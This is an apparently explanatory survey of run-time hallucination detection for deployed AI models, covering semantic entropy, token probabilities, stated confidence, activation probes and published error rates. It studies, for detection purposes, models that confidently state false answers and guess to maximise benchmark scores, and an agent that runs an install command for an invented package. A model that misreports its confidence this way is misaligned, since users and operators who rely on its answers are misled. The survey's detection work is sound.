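# Detecting wrong outputs from deployed AI models at run time

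## What counts as a wrong output, and how often deployed models produce one

A deployed AI model is a trained model in actual use. People or other programs send it requests, and it returns outputs, such as an answer to a question, a label for a scan, a block of code, or a command for another program to carry out. Some of these outputs are wrong. Run-time error detection means finding them while the model is handling real requests, as opposed to during training or pre-release tests. There is usually no correct answer to compare them with.

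In those tests, a developer gives the model hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers and reports the percentage it gets right, say 97%. A law firm that later uses the model gets an answer to a question that probably wasn't in any test, and it can't tell from the 97% rate whether that particular answer is wrong.

A correct answer to one question is weak evidence that a model will correctly answer a near copy of that question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy and arranged them in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family set the same task but differ in names, clause order or the details of a picture. They ran every prompt six times on 18 models. For the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, depending on the model, had failures on only one prompt, and the model got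 the other three right on all six tries. Failures barely clustered within families, though they would have if they came from a missing skill. The models got whole families right only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than they would have if each prompt failed independently.

### Kinds of error

Hallucination is the usual umbrella term for wrong outputs, meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. The term covers failures of factuality, which is whether an output is true of the world, and of groundedness, which is whether the documents or tool results the model received support it. An output can easily meet one standard and fail the other. For example, a summary that faithfully repeats an outdated price list is grounded but false. If the summary also included a correct remark that appears nowhere in the list, that remark would be factual but ungrounded.

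Wrong outputs also have different causes, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, argue that calling them all "hallucination" is unhelpful. They study confabulation, in which an answer is both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a language model is asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a cancer drug. It sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation of the same protein. The instructions are identical each time, and only the random seed differs, the number that steers the model's choice among likely words. A model can also confabulate without ever giving the right answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it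 knew. It returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives every time it is asked the same question. Bad training data, such as text that repeats common misconceptions, can cause it. So can a question's resemblance to a familiar one. Kelly and colleagues describe models that give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even after someone has changed its key constraint. Asking the same model again doesn't expose a consistent error, and asking a different model may not either. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, while the other three prompts produced almost no errors.

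Unsupported use of a document is harder to spot because the document is real. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model claimed that SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cited the SimpleQA paper with the correct details, but that paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. Checking only that the reference exists would not catch this error.

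Faulty reasoning occurs when the model has everything it needs but makes a mistake in working out the answer. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 failures on simple text procedures, nearly all from the smallest models. In 42 of these failures, the model derived the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer.

The last kind of wrong output is a wrong action by an agent, a model that uses tools to do things like run commands, edit files and send messages. One coding error that Fan and colleagues look for is a command to install "pandas-pro", a Python package that does not exist. They examined only the text of the responses, and a programmer who pastes such a command will usually just get an error message. An agent runs the command itself, and if somebody has meanwhile registered the invented name, it installs whatever that person put there. A check therefore has to run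 before the agent acts, whereas an essay can be checked after it is written.

### Why models guess

The explanation from Kalai and colleagues has two halves, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a huge body of text. Suppose that text contains no mistakes at all. Errors arise anyway, and the proof goes through a simpler task: given a plausible statement, decide whether it is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task after a fashion, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. The model's rate of generating errors then obeys

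err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the share of statements that this makeshift classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which the paper argues is small after pretraining. For a person's birthday, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the model has not seen that birthday in training, no pattern in the text helps to tell the right date from a wrong one. The classifier therefore does badly, and the bound implies that the generator must too. By a related result, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

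The bound does not mean that every possible system must make errors. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make none, though it would imitate the text very badly. Post-training, the second stage, could teach models to abstain, that is, to decline when an answer is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute its failure to do so to the way benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average and an abstention scores zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score, and developers who tune for leaderboards end up with models that guess. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess scores 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when p exceeds one half. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge benchmark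 from a firm that tests AI models, uses that scoring for this reason.

The half about exams is an argument from incentives that no experiment has tested, though some evidence fits it. Fan and colleagues ran a side test of 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and research papers and some about invented ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and answer wrongly on the real ones. The researchers guess that real items leave faint traces in the training data, enough to give an attempt some chance of success. This makes errors harder to spot in a live system, because the wrong answers tend to involve real names that a reader has no reason to distrust.

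### What a detector has to work with

A detector is a procedure that scores how likely each output is to be wrong. What the detector can compute depends on who runs it.

- **Text only.** The detector has the request and the answer, and it may put the request to the model again and compare the replies. Many customers who reach a model over the internet have no more than this.
- **Text with token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each position it computes how probable every candidate token is. Some providers return these numbers with the text.
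- **Internal activations.** These are the values that the layers of the network compute on the way to each token. Normally only someone who runs the model on their own machines can read them.

Having less access to a model rules out some detection methods but doesn't always make detection less accurate. When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI did not expose its probabilities or activations, so the researchers had to leave out several methods they had run on open models, including a classifier trained on the network's internal state. They instead sampled several answers, grouped them by meaning, and counted the answers in each group. On the open models, where they could run both versions of their measure, this text-only version did about as well as the one that uses probabilities.

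Looking for signs of doubt in an answer is the easiest text-only check, but it misses most wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to label wrong answers, and it found hedging or alternatives in 39% of the failures by Anthropic's models, 14% of those by Google's and 7% of those by OpenAI's. They did not label the correct answers for comparison, so we don't know whether hedging is more common in wrong answers than in correct ones.

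### Scoring a detector

Take a made-up batch of 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The detector flags every output whose score exceeds a chosen threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half of the alarms in this batch are therefore false, even though the detector's recall and false positive rate look fairly good.

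All three numbers change when the operator moves the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the detector above gives only two scores, flag or no flag, its AUROC can be worked out by counting pairs. The 100 wrong and 900 correct outputs form 90,000 pairs. In 80 × 810 = 64,800 of them, only the wrong output is flagged. Another 23,400 are ties, because both outputs are flagged or neither is. The AUROC is (64,800 + 11,700) / 90,000, or 0.85. Semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement in meaning that Farquhar's group proposed, averaged 0.79 across their tests.

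Precision also depends on how often the model errs. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, flags 16 wrong outputs and 98 correct ones, and its precision drops to 14%. Precision therefore falls as the model improves, and nobody can judge how useful a flag is without some idea of the model's error rate.

### How often models err

Published rates range from a few per cent to well over half, largely because they divide different things by different things.

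Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current in late 2026, tests recall of facts in business, law, health, software and other fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, which include wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has the lowest rate at 4%. When the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 4% of the time and mostly abstained otherwise, so wrong answers make up less than 4% of its responses to all questions.

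The two readings can differ widely for the same model. At its maximum setting, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy on the list, and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is over half, because that rate divides the 12% by the 21% of questions it did not get right. An operator who wants to know how many bad answers will reach users needs the 12%. The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one. A model with very little knowledge can still have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has under two billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

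Models have improved quickly on this kind of question. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one, and the best net scores were barely above zero. The figure of 67 comes from version 1.1, which is harder because it dropped questions that had become too easy.

Fan and colleagues tried to test models on something closer to professional use than recalling a fact. They wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, and the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge looks up each source, checks the claim against the full text where possible, and counts the claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or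 its content does not support the claim. To save money, the team scored only 500 of the 950 conversations. In February 2026 the lowest hallucination rate was 30.2%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, compared with 60.0% for the same model without search.

The 30.2% figure averages three rates per claim with one rate per response, because in coding a single invented package or function makes the whole response count as wrong. It counts unsupported claims, some of which may be true. On about 120 claims that two postgraduates also labelled, the judge matched their verdict on content 88% of the time, which leaves room for considerable error in a rate of 30%. Opus 4.5 is also several releases old by now, though the pattern of its errors will probably last longer than the figure. On research questions, web search cut Opus 4.5's bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of the model's claims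 still had content that the cited source did not support. Search therefore removes most invented citations but is much less effective against real citations attached to the wrong claims. Mistakes also persist within a conversation because the model works from its own earlier replies. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later.

Kelly and colleagues use easy prompts, grouped in families of four, to test whether a model gets simple things right every time. On a single try, the top five models answer 96% to 98% correctly, compared with 91% for individual people who tried the original prompt of each family. A stricter measure requires a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen correct tries in a row. On that measure the same five models average 85.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does best at 92.4%. Small differences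 on a single try become much larger on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict measure, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap and fast model, falls from 68.7% to 18.6%.

These rates don't represent ordinary office work, because a prompt got into the set only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it, more than half of the prompts include an image, and misperceived images account for 73% of the wrong answers. For detection, the more useful finding is that, averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure comes from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from prompts that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Repeating the question can expose errors that appear only on some tries, but answers that are wrong every time will mostly look stable,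 and catching them takes other evidence.

Whoever runs a model has three questions to answer, each needing its own kind of evidence, and a yes to one doesn't answer the others. The first is whether a particular output is right, which takes a signal from the model about that answer or something outside the model to check it against. The second is whether the system is behaving as it did before, which takes records of many outputs over weeks, because models, documents and users all change. The third is whether the organisation is well run, which an auditor can assess, for example against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

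## Estimating uncertainty from token probabilities and repeated answers

An operator without a correct answer for comparison can still estimate how uncertain the model was about its output. Methods for doing this all assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong. They differ mainly in how much computation they need. Some use token probabilities, which the model computes anyway, while others ask the model the same question ten or twenty times.

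### Token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that the model picked gives the probability of the whole answer, and adding their logarithms gives the same information in a handier form:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(token i | question and earlier tokens)

Long answers get low total probabilities whether or not they are right, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and thirty give 0.04. Detectors therefore usually divide the sum of the tokens' log probabilities by the number of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues do this too, though they concede that the correction has little theoretical justification.

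Averaging the token probabilities in an answer can hide a single uncertain token. In "The bridge opened in 1937", the year is the part most likely to be wrong, and the other words are easy to predict. Some detectors therefore use the lowest token probability in the answer instead of the average.

Token entropy also takes in the candidates that the model did not pick. At position t it is

H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

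where the sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more of them. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, describe two common ways to turn these values into one score, a plain average over the answer and a weighted one that counts important tokens more.

Scores based on token probabilities take almost no extra computation, but they reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. Asked for the capital of France, a model may put nearly all its probability on Paris but split it between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". The split looks like uncertainty even though all three answers mean the same thing.

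### Reading the probabilities as a sequence

An average also discards the order in which the uncertainty rose and fell. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps that order by training a small network on the whole sequence. The input for each token is 25 numbers: the log-probabilities of the token the model picked and the 19 likeliest alternatives, plus five summary figures such as the picked token's rank and the entropy of the alternatives. A recurrent network (one that carries a memory along a sequence) with 5 million parameters processes these forwards and backwards. It then averages its internal responses at the 15% of positions where they were strongest and returns a probability that the answer is a hallucination. Unlike a plain average, this method needs labelled training examples, and *HALT* used about 60,000.

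The team scored HALT with macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for wrong outputs with the F1 for correct ones, so a detector that flags everything does badly. On a collection of existing test sets covering ten kinds of task, HALT scored 67.0. Lettuce, a detector about 30 times larger that reads the text, scored 64.0, and a text classifier trained on HALT's own examples scored 61.9. Random guessing in proportion to the labels would score about 51. The order of the tokens matters, since the best model that used only summary statistics scored 43.0. HALT's advantage varied by task. On code, it scored 47.7, while the plain entropy of the alternatives, which needs no neural network, scored 66.7.

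Most of these figures come from a slightly artificial set-up. The team used Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, to compute the probabilities of labelled answers written by many different models, whereas a live detector usually uses probabilities from the model that wrote the answer. Each model also needs its own detector. HALT's score fell from 67.0 to 54.0, barely above guessing, when it was moved from Llama's probabilities to those of Qwen 2.5-7B. Training a new detector takes minutes on a single graphics processor, but an operator would have to notice that the provider had replaced the model and then retrain.

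### The model's own stated confidence

Customers who get only text back can ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. These numbers are calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Detecting errors requires lower confidence on wrong answers than on right ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that is right 82% of the time and always states 82% is perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

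According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, and token entropy from a single answer separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. Stated confidence is more reliable in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), its average correlation with the actual chance of being right was 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Among the non-reasoning chat models, 91.4% of the reported confidence values were multiples of five. Overconfidence also grew with task difficulty, which makes stated confidence less useful for detecting errors because most errors occur on hard tasks.

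*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 frontier models 200 private questions and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline of random guesses with calibrated confidence, while two did better than the human tester. More reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

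Training can improve these numbers. After the calibration training in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of the model's remaining errors had low confidence. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide before answering whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. Prompting alone did not produce reliable decisions, but reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct decision brought Qwen3-4B to a macro-F1 of 0.80 on maths, against 0.76 for the lowest token probability in one answer. The decision concerned whether at least one of five attempts would succeed, so it is more informative about the question than about any particular answer. Fine-tuning the same model to output only the decision instead reduced its maths performance to 13% of the original level.

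### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between the meanings of a model's answers, so that differences in wording alone don't count as disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses. Three of the same researchers had introduced the idea in a 2023 paper.

The operator first asks the model the same question several times, ten in the paper's experiments. The temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, has to be high enough for the answers to vary. A second model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The second model has to check both directions because "he was born in Lyon" entails "he was born in France" but not the reverse. It also has to take the question into account, since the word "Paris"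 entails nothing on its own. The procedure compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

The last step computes the entropy over the groups:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is a group's share of the probability. An operator who can see token probabilities adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to one. Without token probabilities, the operator uses the fraction of answers in each group.

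Suppose ten answers to a question about a founding date fall into groups of six, three and one. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten different dates would give the maximum, 2.30 nats. If all ten answers agree, p is 1 and ln 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0. This is true even if the date they agree on is wrong, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct.

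Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and question set, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five question sets. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple maths problems. The researchers withheld the passages that accompany some of these sets, because the models made too few mistakes to study with the passages included. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Naive entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer, had 0.691. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and measures the probability that it calls the main one true, had 0.698. A classifier trained on internal activations had 0.687, and it got worse when its training questions differed from the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no such training. Its AUROC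 stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

The grouping step also makes mistakes. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The sorter put these into separate groups because the year doesn't entail the day, so the detector flagged a correct answer.

### Longer answers and SelfCheckGPT

Two paragraphs can agree on some claims and not on others. Regenerating a paragraph sentence by sentence doesn't help much, because the new sentence may be about a person's family where the old one was about their job. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each paragraph into single factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then gave three new answers to each question. For each question, the researchers computed the entropy over the new answers and the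 original claim, then averaged the results across all the questions for that claim.

They tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little else about them online, and checked the 150 claims in the biographies by hand. The method beat both P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. But it takes a lot of computation. A biography with seven claims needs at least 21 further answers, in addition to splitting the text into claims, generating the questions and comparing the answers.

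SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) uses repeated sampling to check long text. It compares each sentence of a response with other responses to the same request, on the theory that facts will recur across responses while invented details will vary. One version counts overlapping words, and another uses a small language model to judge whether each sampled response contradicts the sentence. The method's usual test set, WikiBio, consists of 238 biographical passages written by GPT-3.5. Human annotators found 27% of the sentences accurate.

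Shapiro and colleagues set HALT beside both sampling methods, this time on answers that Llama 3.1-8B had written itself. The figures are AUROC.

| Test set | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| XSUM (news summaries) | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

The order changes from one set to the next, so a published average is a poor guide to how a detector will do on an operator's own requests. The figures also depend heavily on the set-up. Shapiro's team took the table's two sampling columns from another group's paper. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports 0.705 for semantic entropy on SQuAD with a closely related model, well above the 0.55 in the table. Scores can also change with how each team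 decides which answers count as correct.

Mathematics is harder for sampling methods than biography. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) collected GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from a US mathematics competition, and 137 of the solutions were fully correct. The detectors recognised wrong solutions well but right ones poorly, and special training on mathematics did not fix this. Comparing the text of two solutions can give the wrong result, because they can share nearly every step but differ in the final number, or reach the same number by different steps.

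Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested hallucination detectors on four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the languages with less training text, but the drop in the detectors' accuracy was often several times smaller.

### Getting by with fewer samples

Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one answer, before any comparisons. If all ten differ in meaning, the sorter has to compare 45 pairs, each in both directions.

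*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) describes a method that reached the same AUROC with 59% of the samples. The method keeps a running estimate of how probability is spread over meanings and measures how uncertain that estimate is. It takes a few samples for easy questions and more for hard ones. Much of its information comes from the probabilities of the answers already sampled. If one answer has a probability of 0.9, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.9, and all other meanings together can have at most 0.1. A single sample can therefore be informative, which it can't be if the method only counts how many answers share each meaning.

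Other methods do not resample. HALT needs only the original answer and its token probabilities. The method in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) needs only the answer's text. It converts each token into a list of numbers with a separate embedding model and fits two simple predictors of how these lists change from token to token, one on correct responses and one on hallucinated ones. It classifies a new response as hallucinated if the second predictor fits it better. Wilson and Akrout report results as good as those of methods that require more computation, though they had only 32 biography passages left for testing. Semantic entropy probes estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activations.

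Sampling more answers doesn't always improve error detection. In the maths test by Yang and colleagues, semantic entropy with five answers scored 0.75, while the lowest token probability in one answer scored 0.76. Self-consistency, which measures how much the five answers agree, scored 0.78.

### Errors made with certainty

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can be wrong without being uncertain. Li and colleagues found that for about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on SQuAD, all ten samples were identical. Ma and colleagues found that in some datasets, nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

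*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detectors catch self-consistent errors, defined as wrong answers whose meaning was repeated in all fifteen further samples. On four open models, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.82 and 0.92 for other errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since semantic entropy measures variation and these errors were selected for having none. Scores below 0.5 are also unsurprising, because correct answers sometimes vary. The drop in methods that don't compare samples is more informative. Average token probability fell to between 0.46 and 0.63, while P(True) did somewhat better, at 0.53 to 0.75.

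The same study compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that trend continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the errors that better models make.

One of several proposed fixes, from Ma and colleagues, uses the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Logits of 20 and 10 for two candidates give the same probabilities as 10 and 0, so the conversion discards how large the scores were. Ma and colleagues argue that low logits indicate a subject on which the model had little training. On questions where every sampled answer agreed, their score reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, which is still too low to rely on alone but better than semantic entropy, which always gets 0.50 on such questions, the level of chance.

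Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on several wordings of each correct answer. Afterwards, its wrong answers varied more in meaning, while its right answers mostly did not. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.732 to as much as 0.839. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.803, so the varied wordings account for only about a third of the gain.

A second model may help more. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Disagreement between two models is therefore a useful warning of an error, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because many models can fail on the same question. In Kelly and colleagues' study, 15 of 18 models failed on the same spatial puzzle.

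*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it knows the right one, so such errors do not come only from false beliefs learned in training. The model counted as knowing an answer if it gave it every time it was asked a plain question. The researchers put a harmless preamble before such questions, for example a child asking for help with a school project, and some answers became wrong. They measured the certainty of each answer by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. They set the threshold between certain and uncertain where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were on the certain side.

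That range covers errors that a change of prompt provoked on questions the models could answer, so it doesn't estimate how many errors in ordinary use are made with high confidence. The effect still looks real, because high-confidence errors under two different preambles fell on the same questions far more often than randomly chosen hallucinations did. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, made hallucinations more confident. About 20% of the raw Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the tuned version's had 0.9 or more.

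The follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), *HACK*, sorts hallucinations by whether the model knows the answer and how certain it is, and puts the share of high-certainty errors among known answers at 9% to 43%. To test the distinction between known and unknown facts, the researchers shifted the models' internal activations towards correct answers, which removed up to 22% of the errors on known facts and less than 8% of those on unknown ones. Some general methods for reducing hallucinations did well on average but failed disproportionately on the high-certainty errors, so an average score can hide the cases that an operator is least likely to catch.

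In long answers, a model can also become certain after making a mistake. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had Qwen3 models write long factual responses and checked the claims by web search. Once a model has written a false claim, the rest of the text builds on it. In the smallest model tested, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Token entropy jumped at the first false claim and fell back by half within one token, but the model's predictions continued to differ from a stronger model's for several more tokens.

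Semantic entropy had the same weakness. It was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, and these later claims were nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). The comparison doesn't include scores for true claims in similar positions, so we can't work out how many of the later false claims a given threshold would miss. Still, it suggests that a flag on one claim is a reason to doubt the text after it, even if the detector doesn't flag that text.

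### How much repeated sampling can still find

Farquhar and colleagues never offered semantic entropy as a detector of consistent errors, but they argue that inconsistent errors, which they call confabulations, were a principal category of error in the models they tested. Their AUROC counted every wrong answer as a target, including the consistent ones that semantic entropy can't detect, and the method still beat a trained classifier that could in principle learn to spot errors of any kind. Their conclusion is reasonable for those models, although a better classifier might have narrowed the gap. Inconsistent errors have been found to become less common as models get larger, which is a reason to check the proportion before applying it to newer models.

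In Kelly and colleagues' test of recent models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model sometimes got right, which suggests that repeated sampling could still catch many errors. But they only counted errors on easy prompts and did not test a detector. The tests of semantic entropy described here used GPT-4 for the biographies and open models of at most 70 billion parameters for the rest, so their results may not hold for a 2026 flagship model.

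In a small test of stated confidence in models of that class, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) asked flagship models from six companies 41 questions about a synthetic set of financial documents, three times each, and requested a confidence score with every answer. All six models were less accurate when the relevant documents were mixed with irrelevant ones. Accuracy for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, fell from 85% to 68%. Sánchez reports that stated confidence was the same whether an answer was right or wrong, and warns that several of the paper's conclusions depend on how the grading program matched answers.

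Five of the six models also took a quiz on reading charts. The stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged 97.9, and 97.1% of its answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 97.8, but only 84.3% of its answers were right. Gemini made more than five times as many mistakes as GPT-5.6-sol, and an operator could not have known this from the stated confidence alone.

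## Reading error signals from internal activations

A language model runs many layers of calculation to produce each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each layer represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Hidden states are among the model's activations. The model turns only the last layer's hidden state directly into probabilities for the next token, so the layers may contain signs of an error that neither the text nor the probabilities show.

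A linear probe is the simplest detector that uses them. It turns one hidden state h into a probability p that the output is wrong:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. Developers find w and b by fitting them to examples labelled right or wrong, and most of the effort goes into labelling. The language model doesn't change, and the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications to the billions that the model performs for each token.

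### Semantic entropy probes

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues at Oxford, 2024) shows how to train probes without knowing any correct answers. The probe learns to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. For each training question, the researchers stored a hidden state from the model's most likely answer. They then sampled ten more answers, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The trained probe predicts this label from the hidden state, so it needs only one answer per question. A version that uses the hidden state at the question's last token needs no answer, so a system could decline to respond before the model writes anything.

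The probe seems to track the model's uncertainty. Giving Llama-2-7B passages that contained the answers to a set of trivia questions raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, although its training had included no such passages.

On question sets like those in training, these probes did about as well as accuracy probes, which learn from right and wrong answers. On a question set left out of training, their AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest this may be because uncertainty is a property of the model, while truth also depends on the world outside it. An accuracy probe may also learn which subjects the model is bad at, which doesn't help on new subjects. Sampling ten answers still detected errors better than either kind of probe.

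Later figures are less encouraging. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, reports that semantic entropy probes on Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of 0.67, 0.54 and 0.70 on three sets of factual questions. It also found that the amount of doubt in a model's wording corresponds to a single direction in its activations. Adding that direction to the hidden states made the model hedge more, and subtracting it made it hedge less. Assertive wording combined with high semantic entropy is a warning sign. A detector that used estimates of both, again without repeated sampling, had AUROCs of 0.74, 0.57 and 0.75.

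A semantic entropy probe also misses consistent errors, as semantic entropy itself does, because training teaches it to treat them as safe.

### Scoring every token of a long answer

A single score for a whole answer can't show which names and dates are invented in a two-page legal summary where most are right. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) describes probes trained to score each token as the model writes it. The work focuses on entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations, because an entity usually starts and ends at definite tokens, whereas a claim can be spread over a sentence.

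To get labels, the researchers had open models write long answers containing many specific facts, including biographies, accounts of court cases and answers to research questions that ask for references. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations and gave each token the label of its entity.

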